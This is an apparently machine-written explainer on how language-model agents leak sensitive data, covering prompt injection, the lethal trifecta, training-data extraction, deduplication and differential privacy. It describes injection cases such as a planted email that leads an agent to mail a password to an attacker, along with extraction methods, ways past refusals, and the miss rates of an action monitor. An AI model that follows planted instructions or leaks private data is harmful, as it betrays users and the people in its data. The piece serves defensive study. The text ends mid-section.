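# Preventing sensitive data leakage from language model agents with tool access

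## What does it mean for an AI agent to leak sensitive data?

A language model agent is software in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other programs, such as those that search files, read mail, open web pages and send messages. An agent leaks data when something it writes or does reveals sensitive information to someone who has no right to it. The model may have memorized this information during training, or the agent may encounter it while working.

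### Weights, context and the agent loop

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. The model computes these probabilities using billions of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Many companies then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own text, such as past conversations with customers.

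The context is all the text available to the model at one moment. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as "the set of tokens included when sampling". The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents and the results of earlier steps.

A context is temporary and belongs to one task. The model's weights are the same for everyone who uses it, and nobody can delete a single sentence from them. If a company deletes a support ticket from its archive, the agent can no longer load the ticket into its context, but a model the company already fine-tuned on the ticket keeps whatever it learned from it.

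By itself, a model only produces text, and it needs tool calls to act. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The model writes structured output that names a tool and supplies its parameters. The surrounding software intercepts that output, carries out the action and returns the result as additional context. An agent repeats this until the task is done. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

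Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a colleague, Dana, the decisions from Tuesday's planning meeting.

1. The context holds the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the employee's request. The model writes a call to the file-search tool.
2. The software runs the search and adds the full meeting notes to the context, including a paragraph about planned redundancies.
3. The model writes a call to the email tool, with Dana's address, a subject line and a body. The software sends the message.
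4. A confirmation enters the context, and the model writes a short closing reply to the employee.

The risk lies between the second step and the third. The model writes the email from everything in the context, and nothing in the loop marks the redundancy paragraph as off limits. If the model includes that paragraph in the email, the email tool will send it.

### Three kinds of leak

**Training text from the weights.** A model can reproduce passages from its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) gives the example of Gmail's autocomplete, which Google trained on users' private messages, so anyone who extracted a unique snippet would see part of someone's mail. An attacker extracts such text by querying the model, often with no more access than an ordinary user has. Training text can also leak without an attacker. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025)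 classifies privacy incidents by whose data leaks and who sees it, and lists innocent users among the people who may encounter regurgitated training text.

Fine-tuning data are at more risk of leaking than the general corpus a model is trained on first. Mireshghallah and Li call verbatim recall of that corpus an overrated threat, because developers train on it only a few times but train on a small fine-tuning set many times. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on financial texts and German hospital records, for tasks in which people's names appeared in the input but never in the answer. The models still output some of the names when prompted with the text that had preceded them.

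A model's weights can still hold sensitive data that direct questions fail to recover. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, taught models pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, then trained them on unrelated text until direct questions recovered fewer of the addresses. In one comparison, further fine-tuning on answers the model itself had generated raised recovery from 42% to 63%. The same fine-tuning did not improve recovery in a matched model that had never seen the pairs. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, so the finding applies mostly to models with public weights. Recovery was also much weaker when the pairings were arbitrary.

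**An agent can send data from its context to the wrong person by misjudgement, without any attack.** *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items, and the agent sends both. Of 15 agents tested on 117 scenarios of this sort, 12 leaked data in more than half, and the average leakage rate was 67.9%. A search procedure had kept scenarios in which other models failed, so the figures are useful for ranking agents but are a poor estimate of how often agents leak data in everyday use.

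Such errors are hard to rule out in advance because the same item can be appropriate in one message and inappropriate in another. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a product-support request. An agent that is allowed to read an item is not necessarily allowed to share it.

An outsider with no login may try to steal data from the agent's context. Evertz and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the model or the developer's instructions, only content inside one of the agent's tools, for example by sending an email to an inbox the agent reads. The attacker must then get the agent to open something secret and send it somewhere the attacker can see.

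Until recently, researchers paid little attention to leakage through agents. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 2.0% dealt with it, while 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data.

### Indirect prompt injection

The outsider's usual method is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads. The model then follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

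Evertz and colleagues tested a simple theft of this kind. A user asks an agent to summarise the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The agent instead fetches a file from the user's cloud storage and emails its contents to the attacker. The file contains a four-digit password, even though the agent has been instructed to keep passwords secret. The theft worked in 99% of 200 attempts with two Llama 3.1 models.

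A comparison with databases shows why a model is open to this. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the model processes them all the same way, by predicting the next token.

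Developers use special markers to label text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train models to prioritize those sources in that order. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why by training small classifiers to predict, from several models' internal activity, which label a piece of text carries. They then put text written like a user's request under the label for tool output. The classifiers should have given almost no probability to "user" if the models relied on the labels, but they gave it as much as 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

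David C suspects that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged party can manipulate into using its privileges. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

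### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction does not always leak data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, generalised from a series of reported flaws in products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

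This kind of theft requires an agent that has access to private data, reads text an outsider could have written, and can communicate externally. If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft fails because there is nothing worth stealing, the outsider has no way to instruct the agent, or the agent cannot send the data out. Meta later based a design rule, the Rule of Two, on the same reasoning.

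Combining the three by accident is easier than it sounds. An inbox contains private data, and any stranger can put text in it, so a single tool that reads and sends email has the whole trifecta. An agent can also communicate externally without sending a message. Willison points out that a request for a web page, an image that loads by itself or a link for the user to click can each carry data to an attacker.

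Willison considers outbound communication the easiest of the three to remove without ruining the product. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but using them to get data out is much harder.

The trifecta describes only theft from the agent's context. An agent can also leak data by sending a misjudged email, even if it has read no untrusted content, and extracting training text from the weights requires only a model that answers questions.

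### A company assistant

A hypothetical mid-sized company gives its staff an assistant built on a model that the company fine-tuned on several years of customer support tickets, to teach it the products and the house style. The assistant reads staff mail and personnel files, fetches web pages and sends email, so it has the full trifecta, and its weights also contain customers' words.

| Secret | Where it sits | How it could get out |
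|---|---|---|
| Customers' names, addresses and complaints in old tickets | Weights | Someone questions the assistant until it reproduces a passage, or a passage surfaces unprompted in a draft |
| Passwords and access keys that customers once pasted into tickets | Weights | As above; whoever obtains a copy of the weights can also search at leisure |
| Salaries, sick notes and warnings in personnel files | Context, once the assistant opens the file | The assistant puts too much into an email to a manager, or a planted instruction makes it mail the file to a stranger |
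| Contract terms, private remarks and password-reset links in staff mail | Context, once the assistant opens the message | The assistant forwards a whole thread where one line would do, or a planted instruction makes it request a web address that contains the text |

Only the leak caused by a planted instruction requires an outsider who intends to cause it. The person questioning the assistant about old tickets might be a curious employee, and the recipient of a salary figure might be a manager who never asked for it.

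The company can use three kinds of protection. Scanners, known in security as data loss prevention tools, check text for sensitive patterns such as card numbers and block or flag what they find. Training methods limit what the model memorises, either by removing repeated passages from the training data or by capping any one record's influence on the model. Restrictions on the agent limit what data it can read and where it can send that data.

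### How tests score a protection

The basic measure of a detector is recall, the share of sensitive items that it flags. A sensitive item it misses is a false negative. If 200 outgoing emails contain a salary and a scanner flags 180 of them, its recall is 90% and it has produced 20 false negatives. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every email would score 100%.

Checks for dangerous actions also produce false negatives. Willison describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026 of auto mode, which automatically checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In the test, 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a routine permission request. They refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands and missed the other 11%.

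Attacks are measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. The 99% that Evertz and colleagues recorded is an attack success rate. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, also described by Willison, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models running auto mode. Models have plainly become harder to fool, but the true rate outside the test could still be slightly above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, no successes in *n* independent attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, here 0.4%. However, the 720 attempts shared 72 scenarios, and if we should count scenarios instead of attempts, the upper limit is nearer 4%.

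A success rate also belongs to the particular attacks in the test. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human attackers, free to adapt, got close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Even an attacker who never adapts can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

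Willison calls a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. At *p* = 0.05, the formula gives an attacker who sends fourteen emails a better than even chance that at least one succeeds.

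## How much of its training data can a language model be made to reveal?

Estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from about 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The estimates vary partly because models differ and partly because researchers count different things.

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that exact passage an unusually high probability because it was in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, because a memorised passage can still be so improbable that nobody will ever see it in an output.

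### Measuring memorisation

One method uses a canary, here a made-up secret that the tester plants in the training data. After training, the tester ranks the canary's probability among those of many similar values that were never in the data. A score called exposure summarises the rank:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 N-\log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here *N* is the number of values in the ranking. A canary that ranks first out of 1,024 has an exposure of 10, while canaries that had no effect on the model average about 1.4.

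High exposure shows that a canary influenced the weights, but not that anyone can extract it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers as canaries in the fine-tuning data of four small models. In one set of runs, the average exposure was 2.5 for a Llama model and 9.0 for a Gemma model, yet both models output at least 94% of the canaries that appeared fifty times. Exposure was also a mediocre predictor of which canaries were extracted. In a random pair of one extracted and one unextracted canary, the extracted one had the higher exposure about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

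In a discoverable extraction test, the tester takes a passage of training data, usually 100 tokens long, prompts the model with the first half and checks whether the output matches the second half word for word. The software picks the most probable token at every step, so each passage either passes or fails. Only someone who already has the training data can run this test.

A model that always picks the most probable token can fail to reproduce a training passage because another token was slightly more probable at a single point. Most products choose tokens partly at random, so the passage might still appear if someone asks often enough. Probabilistic extraction multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens to get the chance *p* that one attempt produces the whole passage. As with repeated injection attempts, the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If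 *p* is 1%, it reaches 95% after 300 attempts.

How much text can be extracted depends heavily on the number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues applied this method to *The Da Vinci Code* and the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Passages covering 12.3% of the book would almost certainly appear within 100,000 attempts each. But passages covering 68.5% of the book were more probable than anything in a newer novel by the same author that the model was not trained on, which is good evidence that it had memorised them. The least probable of these would take around 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract, which at a thousand attempts per second is several times the age of the universe.

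An outsider has no true prefixes to start from, so neither form of prefix test matches what an outsider can do. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, with both a prefix test and an attack that used no training data. The attack generated several hundred billion tokens and recovered just over a third of the passages the prefix test had found, plus 618 it had missed.

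Published percentages also have different denominators. Some are shares of the training data, others of the model's output or of a single book. If a model outputs the same software licence a thousand times, a large share of its output may be copied from training data, even though it has revealed only one public document.

### How an extraction attack works

An attacker without the training data makes the model generate a lot of text, ranks the outputs by how likely they are to be memorised, then checks the likeliest ones against a known source.

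The hard part is ranking a model's outputs by how likely they are to be memorised, because models give high probability both to memorised text and to dull text, such as one phrase repeated over and over. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the first large attack of this kind, dealt with this by comparing the model's probability for a text with a second measure, such as a smaller model's probability or how well an ordinary file-compression program compresses the text. A string of random characters compresses badly, so if the model still predicts it easily, the string was probably in the training data.

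The researchers attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 GB of public web text. They generated 600,000 samples in three ways and ranked them by six criteria, giving 18 combinations. They then inspected 100 samples from each combination, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI check them against the original data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of these 1,800 samples. In the best combination, 67% of the samples were memorised, compared with 9% when plain samples were ranked by probability alone.

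Most of the 604 extracted passages were unremarkable, and news, log files and licences were among the largest groups. But 46 named individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. Some of the text was no longer on the web pages it came from. The researchers inspected only 1,800 of their samples, so 604 is a lower bound and a poor guide to the total.

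### Size, repetition and context

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tried to find that total by running the prefix test on models with public training data. They mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights). They drew about 500,000 passages from the training data, deliberately including many that occurred often, and checked whether each model could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly.

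Three things raised the success rate:

- **Model size.** Each tenfold increase in size added about 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, and success rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies.
- **Context.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages when the prompt contained 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when it contained 450.

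Guessing explains only a small part of the larger models' success at completing the passages. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different data, and the largest completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Using a random sample of the training data, without the extra repeated passages, they estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce at least 1% of its training data.

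The size trend holds within a family of models but can fail badly between families. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a cleaned-up collection that overlapped with GPT-Neo's, reproduced a smaller fraction of GPT-Neo's data than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful cleaning or the difference in data was responsible. Repetition is also an imperfect predictor. T5 models reproduced passages with about 140 copies more easily than passages with more copies, because many of the 140-copy passages were mostly blank space.

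Some passages come out only after a long and accurate prompt, so a tester who uses short prompts will miss them. The need for such a prompt protects these passages from a stranger, but not from someone who has seen similar documents.

### Extraction from commercial models

Nasr and colleagues applied the attack to products whose training data is secret. To verify outputs, they assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They had compared the training data with news articles written later and found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

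ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, initially looked very safe. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to such a match, compared with 0.85% for a sibling model with less training as a conversational assistant. The researchers then found that a certain kind of input made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce web-like text, which raised the rate about 150 times. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They extrapolated that a persistent attacker might obtain around a gigabyte of training data.

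They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. Of these outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in their web collection, though the paper puts the number of people affected in the dozens.

Training the model as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already leaked, it completed 3.5% of them, while the sibling model completed 75%. An auditor who ran only the standard prefix test on ChatGPT would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

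The weakness was specific to that one model. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. Later work has looked for more general causes. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) noticed that memorised text from Llama 2 70B tended to follow a stretch in which the model's next-token predictions were highly uncertain. They built inputs that maximise this uncertainty. With these inputs, 22.2% of 500 outputs contained an exact 50-token copy of public training text, about twice the rate of the next best method.

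Extracting training data from chat models was harder. Ko and colleagues first had to fine-tune the models to weaken their assistant training, and the best exact-match rate was 6.0%, on Llama 3 Instruct 70B. Their headline figure of 18.8% for that model allows up to ten wrong tokens in fifty. The method also requires access to the weights, so it works on open models but not on products available only through a web interface.

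Whole books have come out of commercial products. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for more, and kept asking. Their score counts only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
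|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. It also shows an extreme case, because Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their thirteen books on the grounds that an open model was already known to have memorised them heavily. Even so, most runs recovered 10% of the book or less.

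Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude app by late November 2025, and on December 9 the procedure still worked on some of the systems tested. Newer models have different training data and safeguards, so these percentages may not apply to them, but memorisation still occurs. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

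### Is it only famous text?

The predictability of ordinary prose explains some of the short matches between a model's output and its training data, but not the long ones. Cooper and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They ran the prefix test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. For 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the old passages, and the false-positive rate, measured on the new ones, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match behind the second figure turned out to involve text that was in the training data.

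A stronger objection is that extracted text is mostly public and often repeated. The published results are full of licences, news and bestselling novels. This is partly due to the method, because when the training set is secret, researchers can confirm a passage only by finding it somewhere public. A real private email in the output would look made up. High counts therefore show that models can store long passages, but they are weak evidence of how often models store private ones.

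Rare strings offer a better test, since nobody can guess a random identifier. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* lists nine random strings that GPT-2 reproduced, each from a single web page. This is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it first appears, because each string occurred between 10 and 311 times within its page. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 on the whole collection about twelve times, so even the rarest of the nine went through the model roughly 120 times.

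Repetition also mattered for a set of web links from one page. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced all ten links that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest reproduced none without extra help. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the models they studied rarely memorise text that appears once.

A private detail that appears on only one web page in the pretraining data, the general corpus used for initial training, is unlikely to come out of the models in these studies. The small number of repetitions protects it, so a detail that recurs often enough can leak even if it is obscure. This is why deduplicating the training data is a common remedy.

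### Fine-tuning on private records

Fine-tuning makes many passes over a small dataset, so it often repeats text enough for the model to memorise it. Personal data also needs a different test, because a search for 50-token copies can miss an email address, which is only a few tokens long, while counting every copy of a licence text.

Noor and colleagues directly measured how much personal data models reveal. They inserted each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times into 75,000 ordinary training examples, then fine-tuned models on the data for three passes. They prompted each model with the text that had preceded an address or number, and counted the item as recovered if it appeared in the answer. The table gives the share recovered without any privacy protection during fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

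| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Lucky guessing can't explain these results, because the same models reproduced almost none of the values that appeared only once in their training data. Chance differences between the values can't explain them either. When Noor and colleagues inserted the same 50 values into Gemma 2's training data at different frequencies, recovery rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

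The table does not establish a safe number of copies, because the results depend heavily on the training settings. In a second set of runs, with settings chosen for each model's performance on its tasks, VaultGemma output 96% of the values that appeared ten times, up from none in the first set. Gemma 3 output about 30% of the values that appeared just once, though this varied widely between runs. Text that appears once is therefore not reliably safe in fine-tuning, regardless of what the pretraining studies found.

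The experiment favours the attacker, who knows the exact text before the secret. The fine-tuning may also have made the models more likely to output personal details, because it included a task in which they listed the ones in a passage. But the models are tiny by current standards, and Noor and colleagues tried only simple prompts, with up to ten random samples for each value. Larger models in the earlier studies memorised more, so a company using a larger model shouldn't be reassured by the lower rows.

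### The risk to the company assistant

For the company assistant described earlier, the support tickets are a larger risk than the base model's training data. Pretraining text that an employee extracts was usually on the public web, though revealing it can still harm someone, for instance if the model gives a private person's old contact details to a stranger. The tickets were never public, and the company is responsible for keeping them confidential.

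The tickets are also easier to extract because they repeat so much text. A support conversation often quotes every earlier message, so a customer's signature, with name, address and phone number, or a password pasted into the first message can occur a dozen times in one thread. Training on the data for several passes multiplies the repetition. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, recovery rates for text repeated ten times ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the model and the settings.

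Employees, the likely attackers, are also well placed to extract this data. They know what a ticket looks like, and some know how a particular customer's complaint began, so they can give the model the long, accurate context that an outsider lacks. A customer who wrote once and got a one-line answer is at less risk.

Unlike the researchers who attacked ChatGPT, the company has the tickets its assistant was trained on. Before giving staff access, it can prompt the assistant with the beginning of each ticket and count how many addresses, phone numbers and passwords the assistant reproduces.

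## How far do deduplication and differential privacy prevent extraction?

Deduplication, the removal of repeated passages from training data, can cut the amount of training text a model reproduces about tenfold, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret is protected. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model. However, it considerably reduces what the model learns, and the guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears in several records. The two methods therefore work best together.

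### Removing repeated passages

Web text contains a lot of repetition. C4, a widely used collection of 360 million web documents, contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times, even after its makers had removed duplicate paragraphs. Comparing every pair of documents would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons, so *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced two faster tools for finding duplicates.

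The first removes exact copies of passages:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence of tokens.
2. List every position in the sequence and sort the list alphabetically by the text that starts there.
3. Go through the list once. Copies of a passage now sit next to each other, so it is enough to compare neighbours.
4. Wherever two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, delete the shared passage from one of the documents.

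For example, the sorted suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", and the repeated "ana" begins two neighbouring entries.

The second tool looks for whole documents that are nearly the same, such as travel pages that differ only in the name of the city. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and estimates the similarity *s* of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. To avoid comparing every pair, it gives each document a compact fingerprint, designed so that similar documents probably match. The chance that it picks out a pair is

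$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

The tool has a 99.5% chance of selecting a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.8, a 30% chance at 0.7 and almost no chance at 0.5. It then compares the selected pairs token by token and removes some of the documents in each group of near-copies.

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 dataset, one on C4 with near-duplicates removed, and one on C4 with exact duplicates removed. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. In the original model's output, 1.9% of tokens belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact-duplicate removal. The deduplicated models predicted new text about as well as the original, and training on the smaller datasets took less compute, so developers have little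 reason to skip deduplication.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) explain why deduplication works so well. Models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once, so deleting nine of the ten copies reduces the risk by far more than 90%. Removing exact duplicates also cut the number of distinct training passages in a model's output by a factor of about 20. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because they tested two of the same models and only counted differently.

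### What deduplication misses

In a later prefix test of the same models, Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication helped only with passages that were repeated less often. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, removing exact duplicates lowered the share that the model could complete from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some copies, and that enough copies of a heavily repeated passage remain for the model to memorize it.

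Extra training can also cancel the benefit of deduplication. The open Pythia models come in ordinary and deduplicated versions, and *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the deduplicated ones memorised only slightly less. This may be because their developers trained them for one and a half passes over the smaller dataset. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often one of the models they tested produced training text.

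Deduplication that removes only exact copies may miss a copy with a few changed words, which may still strengthen the model's memory of the original. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token canaries and altered copies of them. They then tried to infer from the model's probabilities which canaries had been in the training data, a technique called membership inference. An altered copy with ten of the 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it had 0.13 to 0.19 of the effect. Paraphrases had 0.13 to 0.34, apparently because they reused some of the original wording.

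Such copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues took passages that occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. After they simulated the standard removal of 50-token matches, an average of 2,500 altered copies of each passage remained, all within 20 edits of the original. They chose heavily repeated passages, so most text will have far fewer. Support tickets, however, are prone to this kind of repetition, because a form letter containing a customer's address may recur with a new date and ticket number each time.

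Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each passage. Models rarely reproduce such text word for word, but a membership test can sometimes detect that it was in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues' best test identified 10% of the passages that had a single copy in the training data, while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 new passages. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model on canaries. Their membership test scored 0.59 for canaries that appeared once and 0.90 for those that appeared ten times, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

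Detecting a passage is much easier than extracting it, so these results alone are not alarming. But fine-tuning can make a detectable passage extractable, as it did for one of the small models described earlier. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

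Differential privacy (DP) compares two imaginary training runs, one with a particular record in the data and one without it. Write *M* for the training procedure, *D* and *D′* for two datasets that differ in one record, and *S* for any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

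Suppose *S* contains every model that would output a certain customer's phone number. Training without that customer's ticket might still produce such a model, with some tiny probability. Adding the ticket can raise that probability to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. The multiplier e^ε is about 7 at ε = 2 and about 3,000 at ε = 8, so small differences in ε matter a lot. The δ term allows for rare failures, and developers set it very low. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure ε-DP.

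The guarantee of differential privacy (DP) covers every way of querying the model, including attacks not yet invented, and it still holds if the attacker obtains the weights. Deduplication offers no comparable guarantee. However, DP's guarantee does not cover information that the model could have learned from other people's records.

### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeatedly draws a batch of examples and computes each one's gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example. It then adjusts the weights by the average of these gradients. An unusual example, such as a message containing a password, can have a very large gradient and so shift the weights strongly towards fitting it.

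The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this in three ways:

1. **Clip.** The software computes each example's gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed length *C*.
2. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and uses the result to update the weights.
3. **Keep account.** After each step it adds to a running total of the privacy spent, and training must stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

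For a batch of *B* examples with gradients *gᵢ*, the update to the weights θ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here η is the step size and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the example contributed. Drawing the batches at random also helps, because an example not in the batch cannot affect that step.

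Differentially private training adds the same amount of noise at each step regardless of batch size, so with a larger batch the noise obscures less of what the examples have in common. Private training therefore works better with large batches, which require a lot of computing power. Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, needed batches of about 518,000 text sequences for each of 100,000 steps.

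### One record or one person?

A DP guarantee is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the model, the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

If a secret occurs in *k* records, a simple calculation called the group bound replaces ε with *k*ε and multiplies δ by

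$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

VaultGemma has an ε of 2 for a sequence that occurs once. If the sequence occurs seven times, the group bound raises ε to 14, and the multiplier e^ε rises from about 7 to about 1.2 million.

User-level protection avoids this by treating everything from one person as a single record, but it requires more noise or a limit on how much each person can contribute. If the company that fine-tunes its assistant on support tickets protects each ticket, a customer who wrote twelve times gets a much weaker guarantee than one who wrote once. Protecting each customer would be better, though a customer's address may still appear in someone else's ticket, such as a neighbour's complaint about a misdelivered parcel.

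### What the guarantee costs

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained with DP from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Google ran the prefix test on about a million training passages and found no memorisation, even when it counted continuations that differed from the original by up to a tenth. Every earlier Gemma model without DP had memorised a measurable amount, including those trained on the same data mixture.

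Differential privacy severely reduces model performance. Google puts VaultGemma about level with ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of claims in model-written encyclopedia articles that the real Wikipedia article supported. The table combines Google's benchmark scores with the paper's results on science articles, all in per cent.

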